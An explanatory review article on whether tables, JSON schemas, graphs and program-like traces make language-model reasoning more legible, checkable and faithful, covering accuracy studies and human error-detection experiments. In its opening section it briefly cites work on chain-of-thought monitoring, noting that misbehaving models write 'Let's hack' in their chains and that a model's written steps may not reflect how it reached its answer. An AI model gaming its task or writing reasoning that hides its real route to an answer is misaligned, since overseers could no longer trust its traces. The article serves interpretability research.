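# Whether structured intermediate outputs make model reasoning more interpretable and checkable

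## What is a structured intermediate output, and what is claimed for it?

A structured intermediate output is a record of reasoning that a language model writes in a fixed form, such as a table, checklist, program-like trace or graph, before answering. Models more often reason in free prose. Researchers have proposed many fixed forms in recent years, some to make models more accurate and some to let people and software inspect how a model reached its conclusion. Researchers can check for accuracy gains with an answer key, but they have no equally simple way to tell whether inspection has improved.

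### Working written out before the answer

A language model produces text one token (a word or a piece of one) at a time. At each step, the model takes in all the text so far, including the user's question, and computes a probability for every token that could come next. Software picks one and adds it to the end, and the computation starts again on the longer text. Inside the network, information passes upwards through a stack of layers, so a result that forms in the upper layers can get back to the lower ones only as written text. For this reason, *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025) describes that text as a form of working memory. A long enough calculation has to pass through the text, though a short one need not.

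A chain of thought is the step-by-step text that a model writes before its answer. In *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Wei, Wang and colleagues (2022) showed that large models write such text when the prompt includes a few worked examples. With eight examples, Google's PaLM model reached the best accuracy then known on GSM8K, a collection of school math word problems. The researchers called the chain "an interpretable window into the behavior of the model", but acknowledged in the same sentence that how to fully describe the model's computation remained an open question.

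Two experiments by Wei and colleagues bear on whether the written steps show how the model reached its answer. The gain in accuracy largely vanished when the model wrote its steps after the answer instead of before, so the steps seem to have contributed to the answers on these problems. Wei and colleagues also read 50 chains that had ended in a right answer and found 48 sound throughout. That is encouraging, but a sound chain shows only that the model wrote correct arithmetic, not whether the arithmetic determined the answer.

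People want to inspect chains for different reasons. A student may want to find where a solution went wrong, and a hospital may need a risk score to follow a prescribed set of rules. Developers watch for misconduct, and Korbak and colleagues report that misbehaving models often write phrases such as "Let's hack" in their chains.

Reasoning written as prose is laborious to inspect. Zhou, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Improving Human Verification of LLM Reasoning through Interactive Explanation Interfaces*, complain of a "wall of text" in which a reader has to parse several sentences and rebuild the argument to find one bad step. Cohen and Cohen (2024) point out in *Watch Your Steps* that a chain of thought can take nearly any form, which makes it hard for software to analyze with a general method.

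### One sum in three layouts

Take a small problem. A shop receives three boxes of 12 pens and sends 5 pens back. How many pens does it have left? A chain of thought might run: "Three boxes with 12 pens in each make 36 pens. The shop sent 5 of them back, and 36 − 5 = 31, so it has 31 pens left." The same working fits in a table:

| Step | Question | Working | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | How many pens arrived? | 3 × 12 | 36 |
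| 2 | How many remain after the return? | 36 − 5 | 31 |

It also fits in a graph whose nodes are values and whose connections are operations:

```
3 boxes ────────┐
                ├─ multiply ─→ 36 pens ─┐
12 pens a box ──┘                       ├─ subtract ─→ 31 pens
                        5 pens back ────┘
```

All three layouts contain the same two operations but arrange them differently. The 36 appears in the middle of the prose, while in the table it is always in the last column of row 1, and the graph shows that 31 depends on 36 and 5. A schema defines the form of a trace by specifying the fields, columns or step types it must have. According to *Correct Answers from Sound Reasoning* (2026), a schema is useful in practice because it puts each claim in a predictable place, so a program can extract it by simple pattern matching, without a second language model to interpret the text.

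Tables are the simplest kind of structure. *Tab-CoT* (Jin and Lu, 2023) prompts a model with little more than a header row like the one above, and the model fills in the rest. In *Table as Thought* (Sun, Deng and colleagues, 2025), the model designs its own columns first.

Checklists and rubrics break a judgement into items with short answers, often true or false, from which a score or verdict follows. In *Breaking the Chain*, Somov, Chaichuk and colleagues (2026) imagine a doctor who corrects one item on a model's diagnostic checklist and expects the diagnosis to change accordingly.

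Program-like traces look like the log of a running program, but no program runs. In Cohen and Cohen's format, every step has a name, inputs and an output, so the pens trace would contain a line such as `multiply(3, 12) returned 36`, and the language model itself writes the 36. Because no code has to run, a step can do things that nobody knows how to write in a few lines of Python, such as naming the sport in which someone "scored a touchdown".

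In an approach known as execution, the model writes real code and ordinary software runs it to compute the answer. *PAL* (2022) sends the code to a Python interpreter. *Faithful Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (Lyu, Havaldar and colleagues, 2023) adds numbered subquestions in plain English, each listing the earlier ones it depends on, so that the program includes its own dependency graph.

Plans and subproblems are coarser. The model either writes a plan, such as "find the number delivered, then take off the returns", before carrying it out, or solves a series of smaller questions in order. *Do Reasoning Representations Help Humans Evaluate LLM Outputs?* (Lim, Shin and Hong, 2026) includes both kinds among the 25 reasoning methods it sorts by shape, from single chains to trees and graphs.

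Developers get a model to follow a schema by putting a header or worked examples in the prompt, using an output mode that enforces a set format, or training the model further. The structure can also be added after the reasoning is written. *VeryTrace* (2026) describes a system that converts prose reasoning into explicit states and checkable claims, and Zhou and colleagues render one worked solution as text, pseudo-code or a graph. Because structure can be added later, Lim and colleagues separate the reasoning trace, which the model wrote before its answer, from the representation that a user sees. A graph drawn from the prose after the model has answered may help a reader a good deal, but it cannot have influenced the answer.

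### Legible, checkable, faithful

Sun and colleagues write that their tables offer "a transparent representation of the reasoning process". This could mean three separate things: that a person can read the table easily, that someone can check it for mistakes, or that it shows where the answer came from.

A trace is legible if a person can follow it easily, whether or not its content is true. In *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*, Emmons, Zimmermann and colleagues (2025) score legibility from 0 to 4 and allow full marks for confused reasoning if a reader can follow it. They separately score coverage, which is whether the trace contains all the steps a reader needs to reach the answer. Correct solutions written in ordinary prose by five models from 2025 averaged above 97 per cent for legibility, with a language model as grader. If that is right, the case for tables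 and graphs has to depend on finer measures than whether a reader can follow them, such as how long reading takes or how often a reader catches an error.

A trace is checkable if a person or a program can test its individual steps for errors. A few lines of code can recompute 3 × 12 in the pens table and confirm that row 2 starts from the result of row 1. Sun and colleagues give the example of a travel plan with a Cost column, which a program can add up and compare with the budget. But a schema settles only where the claims are. *RSAT* (2026) reports on small models fine-tuned to answer questions about tables in structured steps, each citing particular cells. After the first stage of training the format was almost perfect, while the score for whether the cited cells supported the steps stood at about 22 per cent. (*RSAT* uses the word "faithfulness" for that score, which is a different sense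 from the one that follows.)

A trace is faithful if it reflects what actually led the model to its answer. The standard definition of faithfulness, from *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (2020), is "how accurately it reflects the true reasoning process of the model", where "it" is any explanation of a model's output. Jacovi and Goldberg, who wrote the paper, contrast this with plausibility, which is how convincing people find the explanation, and they worry most about explanations that are plausible but unfaithful. In their example, a judge sees a prediction that a defendant will reoffend, reads the accompanying explanation, and assumes it gives the model's real reasons. A correct explanation can also be unfaithful. *Benchmarking Faithfulness* (2023) quotes the researcher Camburu's warning against confusing a faithful explanation with a valid argument for the right answer, since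 the model may have reached that answer another way. Sun's *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) still treats faithfulness, plausibility and usefulness to the reader as separate qualities that each need their own tests.

In the pen example, a trace can have some of these three properties without the others. If the model writes only, "Counting the delivery and allowing for the return, the shop has 31 pens," anyone can follow the sentence, but it contains no intermediate step to test. If the trace is instead two hundred machine-style assignments with names like `v17`, a program could quickly verify them all, but few people would read to the end.

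The table could be unfaithful. The puzzle and its answer may have appeared in the training data, so that the model would have reached 31 from the question alone. The two rows would then be a correct derivation that played no part in the result, and a reader would see the same table either way.

A program can also be faithful but wrong. Suppose the model misreads the return as a second delivery and writes `3 * 12 + 5`, which an interpreter evaluates to 41. The program accurately shows how 41 was calculated, but a check on the arithmetic would not catch the misreading. The survey *Complex Problem Solving in Large Language Models* (2026) makes the general point that an interpreter will run a wrong program just as it runs a right one. Lyu and colleagues accept that this applies to their own method, which reveals the reasoning behind both right and wrong answers.

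### Two routes from question to answer

A simple causal picture helps here. In a faithful case, influence runs from the question to the trace and from the trace to the answer. A second path runs from the question to the answer directly:

```
question ──→ trace ──→ answer
    └────────────────────↑
```

The direct path exists because a model's input when it writes its answer includes the question as well as the table, and the ordinary set-up doesn't require it to use the table. Lyu and colleagues reproduce a case in which a model evidently did not use its intermediate output. Asked how many of 13 Lego sets a boy still had after selling some to buy video games, the model calculated several amounts of money and then answered 0, a number that neither appears in its chain nor follows from it. A reader can see that mismatch, but when the direct path gives the same answer as the trace, the output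 doesn't show that the model bypassed the trace.

A model can solve easy problems without relying on its written steps. Korbak and colleagues argue that a model needs written steps only when a task takes more serial reasoning than it can do internally, and a current model surely doesn't need them to compute three times 12 minus 5. They also expect fewer tasks to need written steps as models improve. They caution that rewarding a model for the style or steps of its chain could make the chain a less faithful record, and teaching a model to fill in a schema applies roughly that kind of pressure. How much harm this does, if any, is an empirical question.

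*Faithfulness as Information Flow* (Jia, Benton and Easley, 2026) expresses this picture as three conditions in terms of the question *Q*, the trace *T* and the answer *A*.

- The trace is sufficient if it leaves little doubt about the answer. In symbols, the entropy *H*(*A* | *T*), a measure of the uncertainty that remains about *A* once *T* is known, is low.
- It is complete if the question adds almost nothing about the answer once the trace is known, so that the conditional mutual information *I*(*Q*; *A* | *T*) is close to zero. A hint in the question that sways the answer without showing up in the trace breaks this condition.
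- It is necessary if the answer depends causally on the trace, so that changing *T* changes *A*.

The table with the memorised answer is sufficient, since anyone who reads it knows that the answer will be 31. It is also complete, because the question adds no further information. But it is not necessary, and Jia and colleagues stress that reading transcripts can never reveal a failure of that kind. Both paths may also influence the answer at once, which fits Jacovi and Goldberg's view that faithfulness is a matter of degree.

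So the three claims need different evidence. Whether a layout is legible depends on its readers, so it has to be tested with people. Zhou and colleagues gave 125 participants worked solutions, most with a planted mistake, and recorded whether they identified the faulty step and how long they took. Lim and colleagues asked 50 people to compare six formats and measured their preferences separately from their success at finding errors. This was sensible because people may like a layout that does not help them check.

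Checkability calls for automatic audits, in which a program tests many traces and researchers see whether the traces that fail are the flawed ones. *Semi-structured LLM Reasoners Can Be Rigorously Audited* (Leng, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) describes an audit for medical scoring rules that counts the rules a trace lists and the steps that apply a rule, then flags any mismatch. An audit must also pass sound traces, because one that raises constant false alarms is of little use.

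Neither human judgement nor better performance by users can show that an explanation is faithful. Jacovi and Goldberg rule out human judgement because people who already understood the model well enough to judge would not need the explanation. They rule out user performance by imagining a system that highlights random content words when its answer is right and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. Users would soon learn which answers to trust, but the highlighting would reveal nothing about how the system decided.

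An intervention, meaning a deliberate edit to the trace, can test necessity. For example, we could change the 36 in the pens table to 40, remove the second result, and let the model continue. The table would then imply 35. Somov and colleagues build their tests on tasks of this sort, where a fixed rule computes the answer from the structure and every edit has exactly one correct consequence. They find that models often fail to follow the edit. If the model still answers 31, it may have ignored the table all along, or it may have gone back to the question, found that three twelves do not make 40, and corrected the sum. In both cases the answer after the edit drew on the direct path, but it is harder to tell whether the model also used that path before the edit.

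## How do models reason in tables, and does the format help or hurt accuracy?

Researchers who built tabular reasoning methods judged them almost entirely by final-answer accuracy. Tables have raised accuracy on some tasks and lowered it on others, sometimes by more than ten percentage points. Accuracy does not show whether a table is legible or faithful, but few developers will adopt a format that makes a model less accurate. The experiments also contain some useful hints about what a model does with the cells it fills in.

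### Filling in a table row by row

Tab-CoT, which Jin and Lu introduced in 2023, grew out of a technique in an OpenAI demonstration. The demonstration's prompt included the line `|Fruit|Color|Flavor|`, and the model continued with a table that had those columns. To apply this to reasoning, Jin and Lu gave a model the question "a=2, b=3, what is 2\*a+3\*b?" followed by the header `|step|solution|`, and it wrote four rows that led from the formula to 13.

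Their standard header has four columns. The `step` column numbers the rows, `subquestion` states what the row has to settle, `process` holds the working, and `result` holds the row's own answer. For the pens problem, the complete text would look like this:

```
A shop receives three boxes of 12 pens and sends 5 pens back.
How many pens does it have left?
|step|subquestion|process|result|
|1|How many pens arrived?|3 * 12|36|
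|2|How many remain after the return?|36 - 5|31|
the answer is 31
```

The user supplies the question and the header, and the model writes the two rows. It fills the table left to right and top to bottom, so when it reaches the last cell of row 2, its input contains the question, the header, all of row 1 and the three cells to the left. A second prompt then adds the words "the answer is", and the model completes the line. Jin and Lu added this prompt because the final answer is not always in the last cell. However, since the answer need not match any cell, the model can still go directly from the question to the answer without using the table.

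Jin and Lu also ran some small tests on partly filled tables of numbers that followed a pattern. In one, they planted a mistake in a row and asked the model to continue, and it still wrote the correct entries in that row. In another, they skipped from step 6 to the first two entries of step 9. The model wrote 13 next, which fits the entries beside it, rather than 11, which would have continued the pattern down the column. When they replaced the vertical bars with commas, the model no longer followed the pattern at all.

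They took these results as evidence that a model can reason down columns and along rows at once, and saw its recovery from the planted mistake as a strength. The recovery is also a warning for anyone auditing a table, because a cell evidently did not follow from the one to its left, though a reader would naturally assume that it did. These were single examples on one model, so they show that this can happen but not how often.

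The main benchmarks used six sets of arithmetic problems and two OpenAI models of the GPT-3 family, one with extra training on program code. With the code-trained model, the table header averaged 62.6 per cent accuracy, against 49.5 for the prose prompt "Let's think step by step". With the other model, prose led by 60.4 to 58.6. The best table average was therefore 2.2 points above the best prose average. When the prompt also included worked examples, the lead shrank to one point, all of it from a single dataset. On GPT-3.5, a newer model, tables led by 78.9 to 76.3.

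Tab-CoT's scores are out of date. With the code-trained model of 175 billion parameters, it solved 44.4 per cent of GSM8K problems when given only the table header and 61.6 per cent with worked examples. In *Constrained Decoding* (2026), Nguyen, Silva and colleagues report that an open model with 9 billion parameters solved more than 90 per cent of the same problems in every format they used.

The finding that column names affect accuracy has probably aged better. When the task was to say whether a coin was still heads up after several people had each flipped it or left it alone, the prose prompt scored 91.4 per cent and the general four-column header 85.0. A header made for the task, `|step|name|flip or not|result|`, scored 96.2, but one that looks just as sensible, `|step|initial coin state|flip or not|next coin state|`, scored 68.0. Jin and Lu think this header cut the links between rows.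 On another puzzle, joining the last letters of four names, the general header scored 25.2 per cent and a tailored one 72.8. Choosing columns to make a table easier to audit can therefore also change how accurately the model reasons.

A model can also fill every column of a well-formed table without showing any working. One of Jin and Lu's examples asks how many coins Gretchen has in total if she has 70 gold coins, 30 more than she has silver. The model without code training copied the whole puzzle into each `process` cell, then gave "100 coins" as the number of silver coins.

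### Columns as constraints

In Table as Thought, Sun and colleagues have the model design its own columns for each question. The model first lists the conditions that a good answer must meet, including unstated ones, and then chooses columns for the information needed to check them. Each row is one "thought". The model starts with an empty table. In each round, it looks for missing information, adds, changes or deletes rows, and checks the result against the question. It stops when it judges the table complete and correct, or after ten rounds.

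The model normally does the checking itself. In one variant, it also writes rules such as the budget limit into the schema, and ordinary software checks whether they are met.

The researchers used a control called Text as Thought, which runs the same loop of reflecting and revising, but in prose. The difference between the last two columns below is therefore a better estimate of the table's effect than a comparison with ordinary prompting would be. The figures are percentages of correct answers from OpenAI's GPT-4o and the smaller GPT-4o-mini.

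| Task | Model | Direct question | Chain of thought | Prose loop | Table loop |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Calendar scheduling | GPT-4o | 64.0 | 64.5 | 69.4 | 74.8 |
| Calendar scheduling | GPT-4o-mini | 36.2 | 38.4 | 38.4 | 42.3 |
| MATH500 (competition math) | GPT-4o | 75.0 | 72.2 | 72.6 | 64.2 |
| MATH500 (competition math) | GPT-4o-mini | 65.4 | 65.2 | 63.4 | 47.8 |
| GSM8K (school math) | GPT-4o | 95.4 | 95.9 | 95.7 | 94.1 |
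| GSM8K (school math) | GPT-4o-mini | 93.9 | 93.6 | 92.9 | 92.4 |

Tables helped with calendar scheduling, where the model has to find a meeting time that suits everyone. The task seems to suit a table because it already lists the same kind of facts about each person. But when Sun and colleagues kept the table and removed both the schema design and the checking step, GPT-4o-mini scored 32.7 per cent, below the 36.2 per cent it got from a direct question. Most of the benefit seems to have come from deciding in advance what to write down and checking it afterwards.

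More detailed tables helped only the stronger model. GPT-4o scored 72.9 per cent with one row for the whole problem and 80.3 per cent with several rows of intermediate steps. GPT-4o-mini did slightly worse with the extra rows.

On competition math, GPT-4o scored 8.4 points lower with the table than with the prose loop, and GPT-4o-mini scored 15.6 points lower. Sun and colleagues suggest that models may be overfitted to math problems in their usual form. They also point out that GPT-4o's tables solved some problems that other methods missed, including 4.4 per cent of MATH500 that the model got wrong when asked directly. But the table scored 10.8 points lower than asking directly, so it must also have failed on about 15 per cent of MATH500 that the model got right when asked directly.

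Almost every attempt failed on TravelPlanner, a benchmark of multi-day trips with budgets and common-sense requirements. GPT-4o-mini produced a fully acceptable plan 0.6 per cent of the time when asked directly, and never when it designed its own table, with or without automatic checks. With a schema supplied by the researchers, it reached 1.1 per cent. These figures correspond to one and two successes in 180, so the ranking means very little. *Tables as Thought* (Sun, Deng and colleagues, 2025), the workshop version of the paper, claims that the method "excels in planning tasks", which holds for the calendar tasks but not for the trips.

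The failures occurred because the model's own schema often had a single "Dining Options" column where the supplied one had breakfast, lunch and dinner, and the model then tended to plan one meal a day. A sample plan in the paper's appendix, for a three-day trip from Oakland to Tucson on $1,400, shows another weakness. Its costs for the first two days add up exactly, leaving $735, but the row for day 2 includes both a drive of 12 hours and 40 minutes back to Oakland and visits to two attractions in Tucson. Columns make some errors easy to catch, but they don't help with errors that no rule checks for, so a program that added up the cost column would pass this plan.

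The method also depends on a model that can follow a complicated schema. In 100 trials on calendar problems, the 8-billion-parameter version of the open model Llama 3.1 never completed the procedure, and the 70-billion-parameter version failed to complete it 63 times.

### When the table is the data

Tab-CoT and Table as Thought turn questions without tables into tables. *Chain-of-Table* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) addresses questions about existing tables. In its opening example, a table has each cyclist's name and nationality in the same cell, and both prose reasoning and a generated database query failed on it.

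One method changes the table until the answer is easy to read off. At each step, the model chooses an operation from a fixed set, such as adding a column, selecting rows, grouping or sorting. It then fills in the details, like which rows to keep. Software carries out the operation and passes the new table back to the model, which chooses the next operation. When the model signals that it has finished, it receives the question and the latest table and writes the answer.

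A row in Tab-CoT is part of the model's written account of its reasoning, while a table in Chain-of-Table is the input to the next step. Chain-of-Table's final prompt contains the transformed table but not the original, so the model cannot recover rows that an earlier operation wrongly dropped. This makes it harder for the model to answer without relying on the intermediate tables, but still possible, because the model chooses every operation and writes the answer itself.

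On WikiTQ, a set of questions about Wikipedia tables, Google's PaLM 2 model scored 67.3 per cent with this method, compared with 60.4 with a chain of thought and 61.5 with the best rival method. On TabFact, where the model judges whether statements about a table are true, it scored 86.6 per cent with the method and 79.1 with a chain of thought. The gains over the best rival were smaller with GPT-3.5 and Llama 2, at between one and about three points.

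All three papers make some claim about what a person can see in the tables, but none tested it on people. Jin and Lu suggest at the end of their paper that their tables "may help people to observe and interpret" how models break problems down. The closest they come to evidence is an example in which the table took 28 words and the prose 140. Sun and colleagues call their tables transparent, but they measured correct answers, whether plans met constraints, and how often the procedure finished. Wang and colleagues argue that intermediate tables represent thoughts better than free text. Their support is accuracy on two datasets and, on a third, the overlap between the model's wording and a reference answer.

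### The dispute over required formats

While these methods were appearing, developers were asking models for output in JSON, a text format in which each value sits under a named field that software can find. Tam, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Let Me Speak Freely?*, asked whether this made the models reason worse, and answered that it did. They gave five models the same tasks in prose and in several required formats, with nine variations of wording for each. Four of the models had these average scores on GSM8K:

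| Model | Prose | JSON, fields not specified | JSON, fields specified | JSON responses that software could not parse |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 89.3% | 89.7% | 89.2% | 0.03% |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 86.5% | 87.0% | 23.4% | 60.1% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 76.0% | 74.7% | 49.3% | 0.1% |
| Llama 3 8B | 75.1% | 64.7% | 48.9% | 22.8% |

Tam and colleagues concluded that stricter formats generally harm reasoning more, and that parsing failures were not the main cause. The GPT-3.5 Turbo results support this, since its score fell by 27 points with almost no parsing failures. The Claude 3 Haiku results do not, because its score fell by 63 points while 60 per cent of its responses could not be parsed, which suggests that broken JSON explains most of the fall. Gemini's score did not fall.

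By contrast, structured output often improved accuracy on classification tasks, where limiting the model to a short list of answers leaves fewer ways to make mistakes. When Gemini had to choose among 49 diseases for a patient, it scored 41.6 per cent in prose and 84.9 per cent in JSON mode, in which the provider enforces valid JSON.

Kurt replied for .txt, a company that makes software for enforcing formats, in *Say What You Mean*. The reply's best point is about the prompts for the task of joining last letters. The prose prompt described how the response should look, but the JSON-mode prompt for Llama 3 8B contained only the instruction "You must use the tool". It did not describe a tool or schema, or mention JSON, so a person could not have followed it either.

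Kurt also objected to the scoring. Tam and colleagues had used a second language model to extract the answers from the prose. Kurt scored one set of recorded responses in three ways and got 35 per cent correct with a strict text pattern, 57 with the second model, and 61 with a looser set of patterns. The choice of scorer alone therefore changed the result by 26 points, about as much as the format did for GPT-3.5 Turbo on GSM8K.

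Kurt reran the three reasoning tasks on Llama 3 8B with a better prompt that included a worked example in JSON, and structured output scored higher than unstructured output on all three (78 to 77, 77 to 73 and 44 to 41 per cent). Kurt's employer sells structured-output technology, though Kurt published the code. The leads are also small. The largest, four points, is six questions on a test of 150. Still, the rerun shows that the large losses in the original paper were avoidable for this model.

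A later test of Google's Gemini models supports the complaint about prompts. According to *The good, the bad, and the ugly of Gemini's structured outputs*, JSON did about as well as prose overall across both ways of requesting it, through the prompt and through the model's settings. When only the settings contained the schema, JSON scored 86.2 per cent on tracking shuffled objects, against 97.2 per cent for prose.

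Nearly all of this evidence has the same limit. Tam and colleagues used one field for reasoning, written in ordinary prose, and another for the answer, as did most later tests in the dispute. These experiments therefore measure how putting a chain of thought in a wrapper affects accuracy. They don't test a schema that breaks up the reasoning itself, which is much harder for a model to follow. Sun and colleagues' comparison of two loops comes closer to testing this, and its results were mixed.

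### How a format can change the answer

The simplest way a format can affect accuracy is through the order of its fields. In JSON mode, GPT-3.5 Turbo put the answer before the reasoning in every one of its responses to the last-letter task, and it scored 1.8 per cent, compared with 56.7 per cent in prose. Wei and colleagues had already found that steps written after an answer do little for accuracy. The blog post *Structured outputs* gives two schemas that contain the same two fields in opposite orders. A program that reads the finished record can treat them as equivalent, but they are different tasks for a model that writes from left to right, because reasoning written after the answer cannot contribute to it.

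Filling in a table can amount to answering before reasoning, even without an obvious answer field, because the cells may themselves be the conclusions. Lee, D'Antoni and Berg-Kirkpatrick (2026), in *The Format Tax*, found an example in Nemotron 3 Nano, a small open model, on logic puzzles in which several clues together determine who owns what. When the model could choose its own layout, it started with a table, filled it in before working through the clues, and then built on its wrong entries. A JSON schema with a reasoning field made it take the clues in order, and its accuracy rose by about eight points.

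Constrained decoding is the second suspect. At each step, software compares the model's possible next tokens with the schema, sets the probability of every forbidden token to zero, and scales up the rest so that they again add up to one. Critics worried that this pushes a model away from what it would otherwise have written. Nguyen and colleagues show that, under certain conditions, it cannot make a right answer less likely. Hold the prompt and the reasoning fixed, and let *P*(*y*) be the probability that the unconstrained model writes the right answer *y*. With the constraint it becomes

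*P*′(*y*) = *P*(*y*) / *Z*

where *Z* is found by taking, at each token of the right answer, the total probability that the model gave to permitted tokens, and multiplying these totals together. *Z* cannot exceed one, so *P*′(*y*) is at least as large as *P*(*y*), as long as the schema permits the right answer. Suppose that after its working on the pens problem a model gives probability 0.6 to "31", 0.3 to "thirty-one" and 0.1 to "36", each as a single token, and the schema accepts only digits. Then *Z* is 0.7, and the probability of "31" rises to about 0.86.

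The condition that the reasoning stays fixed matters a lot, because a schema for a reasoning table constrains the reasoning as well. Nguyen and colleagues say that constraining the reasoning could help or hurt, since a constraint may rule out good lines of reasoning along with bad ones. They tried a very mild constraint, forcing models to begin with "Let's think step by step". It usually helped, but it lowered one model's score by 6.6 points on a set of competition problems.

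Lee and colleagues tested models first with a prompt that requested a format, then with the same request enforced by constrained decoding. Across six open models, the request alone lowered accuracy by 3.9 points on average, and enforcement lowered it by a further 1.6. Of the 39 combinations of model, task and format with a statistically significant effect, 36 showed it without enforcement. Nguyen and colleagues agree that the prompt is the main source of the loss, but found that enforcing the format with the same prompt generally helped.

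The remaining disagreement may come largely from scoring. When a response did not fit the schema, Lee and colleagues tried to extract the answer anyway, while Nguyen and colleagues counted it as wrong, even if the only fault was a code-block marker around valid JSON. Under that rule, Gemma 2 9B scored zero on GSM8K when asked for JSON and 86.7 per cent when forced to produce it, a gain that surely did not come from better arithmetic alone. Some of the other gains came from telling the software more about the answer, such as that it must have exactly four letters. When Llama 3 8B wrote its reasoning in prose and only the answer in JSON, constraining the format alone did not improve its score on the last-letter task, but also fixing the answer's length raised it by 17.4 points.

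Forcing a model to use an unfamiliar format can still sharply reduce its accuracy. GPT-5.4 nano, a small OpenAI model, solved 88.9 per cent of competition problems in free text, but 29.5 per cent when Lee and colleagues forced it to write XML, another format with named fields. In XML, it put placeholders such as "Proceed to solve by algebraic constraints" in the answer field. It did not have this problem in JSON. Lee and colleagues suspect that OpenAI trained the model for structured output in JSON and that the skill did not transfer to XML.

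Small models seem to have the most trouble with structured formats. *The Constraint Tax* (2026) argues that for a model with fewer than 3 billion parameters, keeping track of field names, quotation marks and brackets can be a significant part of the work, and warns of a "wrong answer, valid schema". Nguyen and colleagues found an example in a somewhat larger model, Llama 3 8B. On a harder version of the last-letter task with eight names, the model produced valid JSON every time under constraint but got only 2.4 per cent of the answers right. It got 28.7 per cent right when it could reason in prose and give only the answer in JSON.

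Structured formats may also hurt self-correction. *From Hallucination to Structure Snowballing* (2026) reports that accuracy fell from 50 to 38 per cent when a model had to reflect on its own work under a strict schema. The constraint turned 23 right answers wrong and 11 wrong answers right, a difference just short of the usual threshold for statistical significance (*p* = .059).

Structured formats may also reduce accuracy by changing the length of the response. Lee and colleagues compared about 110,000 pairs of free and structured responses to the same questions. The structured response was shorter in 71 per cent of cases, and right answers most often became wrong where the format had shortened or lengthened the response most. A trace one-fifth as long, like Jin and Lu's 28-word table, may be easier to read, but the reasoning will be worse if the model needed the missing words to work out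 the answer.

### Newer models, and reasoning before formatting

Asking for a structured format largely no longer hurts accuracy in several newer commercial models. In Lee and colleagues' tests, Claude Haiku 4.5, Grok 4.1 Fast and GPT-5.4 nano did as well or slightly better on average when the prompt asked for a format, provided that GPT-5.4 nano wasn't forced into one it handled badly. Asking for JSON without enforcing it raised GPT-5.4 nano's score on the logic puzzles by 13.5 points. After reading a sample of the improved answers, the researchers concluded that the template had helped the model work out what each clue implied. Sun and colleagues saw something similar with calendar puzzles, which also require satisfying several conditions at once. The general claim that structure harms reasoning is therefore too strong even for older and smaller models, and it looks wrong for current commercial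 ones.

When a required format lowers a model's accuracy, the most dependable remedy is to let the model reason first and format its answer afterward. Lee and colleagues had open models answer freely and then, in a second pass, rewrite the response in the required format. Compared with doing both at once, this significantly improved results in 42 of 72 combinations of model, task and format and worsened them in two. Letting the model think in a hidden scratchpad before it wrote the structured response gave larger gains on average, but worsened results in 11 combinations. *Thinking Before Constraining* (Nguyen, Silva and colleagues, 2026) describes a single-pass method in which the model writes free prose until it produces a particular token, then follows a schema.

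These remedies recover the accuracy by moving the reasoning out of the structure. In the two-pass version, the model writes the table or JSON record after the answer, so the structure plays no part in producing the answer. With a hidden scratchpad, the model reasons before it writes the structure, and the user may never see that reasoning.

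## Do people find errors more easily in structured reasoning?

A table or graph might help someone check the reasoning even if software adds it after the answer. Two controlled experiments have tested whether people find mistakes more easily in structured reasoning, and their results differ. In one, students who saw solutions as interactive graphs caught more planted errors than students who read solutions as prose. In the other, people located errors best in an ordinary chain of thought, even though slightly more of them preferred a format with an explicit plan.

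The first experiment changed how a fixed piece of reasoning was displayed, while the second changed the reasoning itself by prompting a model in different ways. That difference probably explains much of the conflict, but both experiments also have weaknesses that limit the conclusions they can support.

### The same solution in four layouts

Zhou and colleagues started from 500 worked solutions to GSM8K problems, each four to seven steps long. Fifty were sound. The other 450 contained planted errors of nine types, such as a wrong calculation, a missing step, an invented fact or a botched unit conversion. (One of their problems asks for the square footage of a bathroom that is 10 six-inch tiles wide and 20 long, which leaves plenty of room for that last mistake.)

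Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet tagged the facts, calculations, variables and faulty step in each solution. A language model then combined the tags with fixed templates to produce four versions of each solution, all with the same reasoning and mistake. The baseline was plain prose, and an interactive prose version showed the text one step at a time. A pseudo-code version put each step on its own line beside a running display of the variables. A graph version showed values as nodes and operations as links between them.

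The 125 participants were undergraduates at two American universities. Each saw ten solutions in a single layout, judged whether each was correct, and typed in the faulty step if they thought there was one.

| Layout | Solutions judged correctly | Faulty step identified | Average time per solution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prose | 73.5% | 66.1% | 64.7 seconds |
| Interactive prose | 80.6% | 79.3% | 59.5 seconds |
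| Interactive pseudo-code | 82.5% | 80.1% | 60.1 seconds |
| Interactive graph | 85.6% | 85.2% | 57.9 seconds |

Accuracy was higher with all three interactive layouts than with prose, and the difference was statistically significant on both measures. The three layouts did not differ significantly from one another in overall judgements, so the graph's lead over the other two may be due to chance. None of the pairwise differences in time was significant either. The graph group was about seven seconds faster than the prose group, but the standard deviation within each group was around 40 seconds.

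### Nine wrong solutions out of ten

Each participant saw nine flawed solutions and one correct one, so someone who answered "incorrect" every time without reading them would have scored 90 per cent, which is higher than any group's average.

This doesn't make the result worthless, and a little arithmetic shows what survives. Let *d* be the share of flawed solutions that a group marked as wrong, and *f* the share of sound solutions that it marked as wrong. Then

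accuracy = 0.9*d* + 0.1(1 − *f*)

For the prose group, accuracy was 73.5 per cent, so *d* must lie between 70.6 per cent (if *f* is zero) and 81.7 per cent (if *f* is one). For the graph group, *d* must lie between 84.0 and 95.1 per cent. The two ranges don't overlap, so the graph group did catch more of the errors. But the accuracy score contains almost no information about *f*, the rate of false alarms. A layout that only made people more suspicious would raise both *d* and *f* and would score very well on this test. Someone who pressed "incorrect" at random for 85 per cent of solutions would score 78 per cent, which is higher than the prose group's score.

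Localisation is better evidence, because people can suspect an error without knowing which step contains it. Someone guessing among four to seven steps would pick the faulty one between 14 and 25 per cent of the time, so the graph group's 19-point lead on this measure must come mostly from people who had found the mistake.

Zhou and colleagues acknowledge the imbalance. They say a balanced design would have needed 18 questions, nine with sound solutions and nine with flawed ones, which would have tired participants. They could instead have shown each person five of each and rotated the nine error types across participants.

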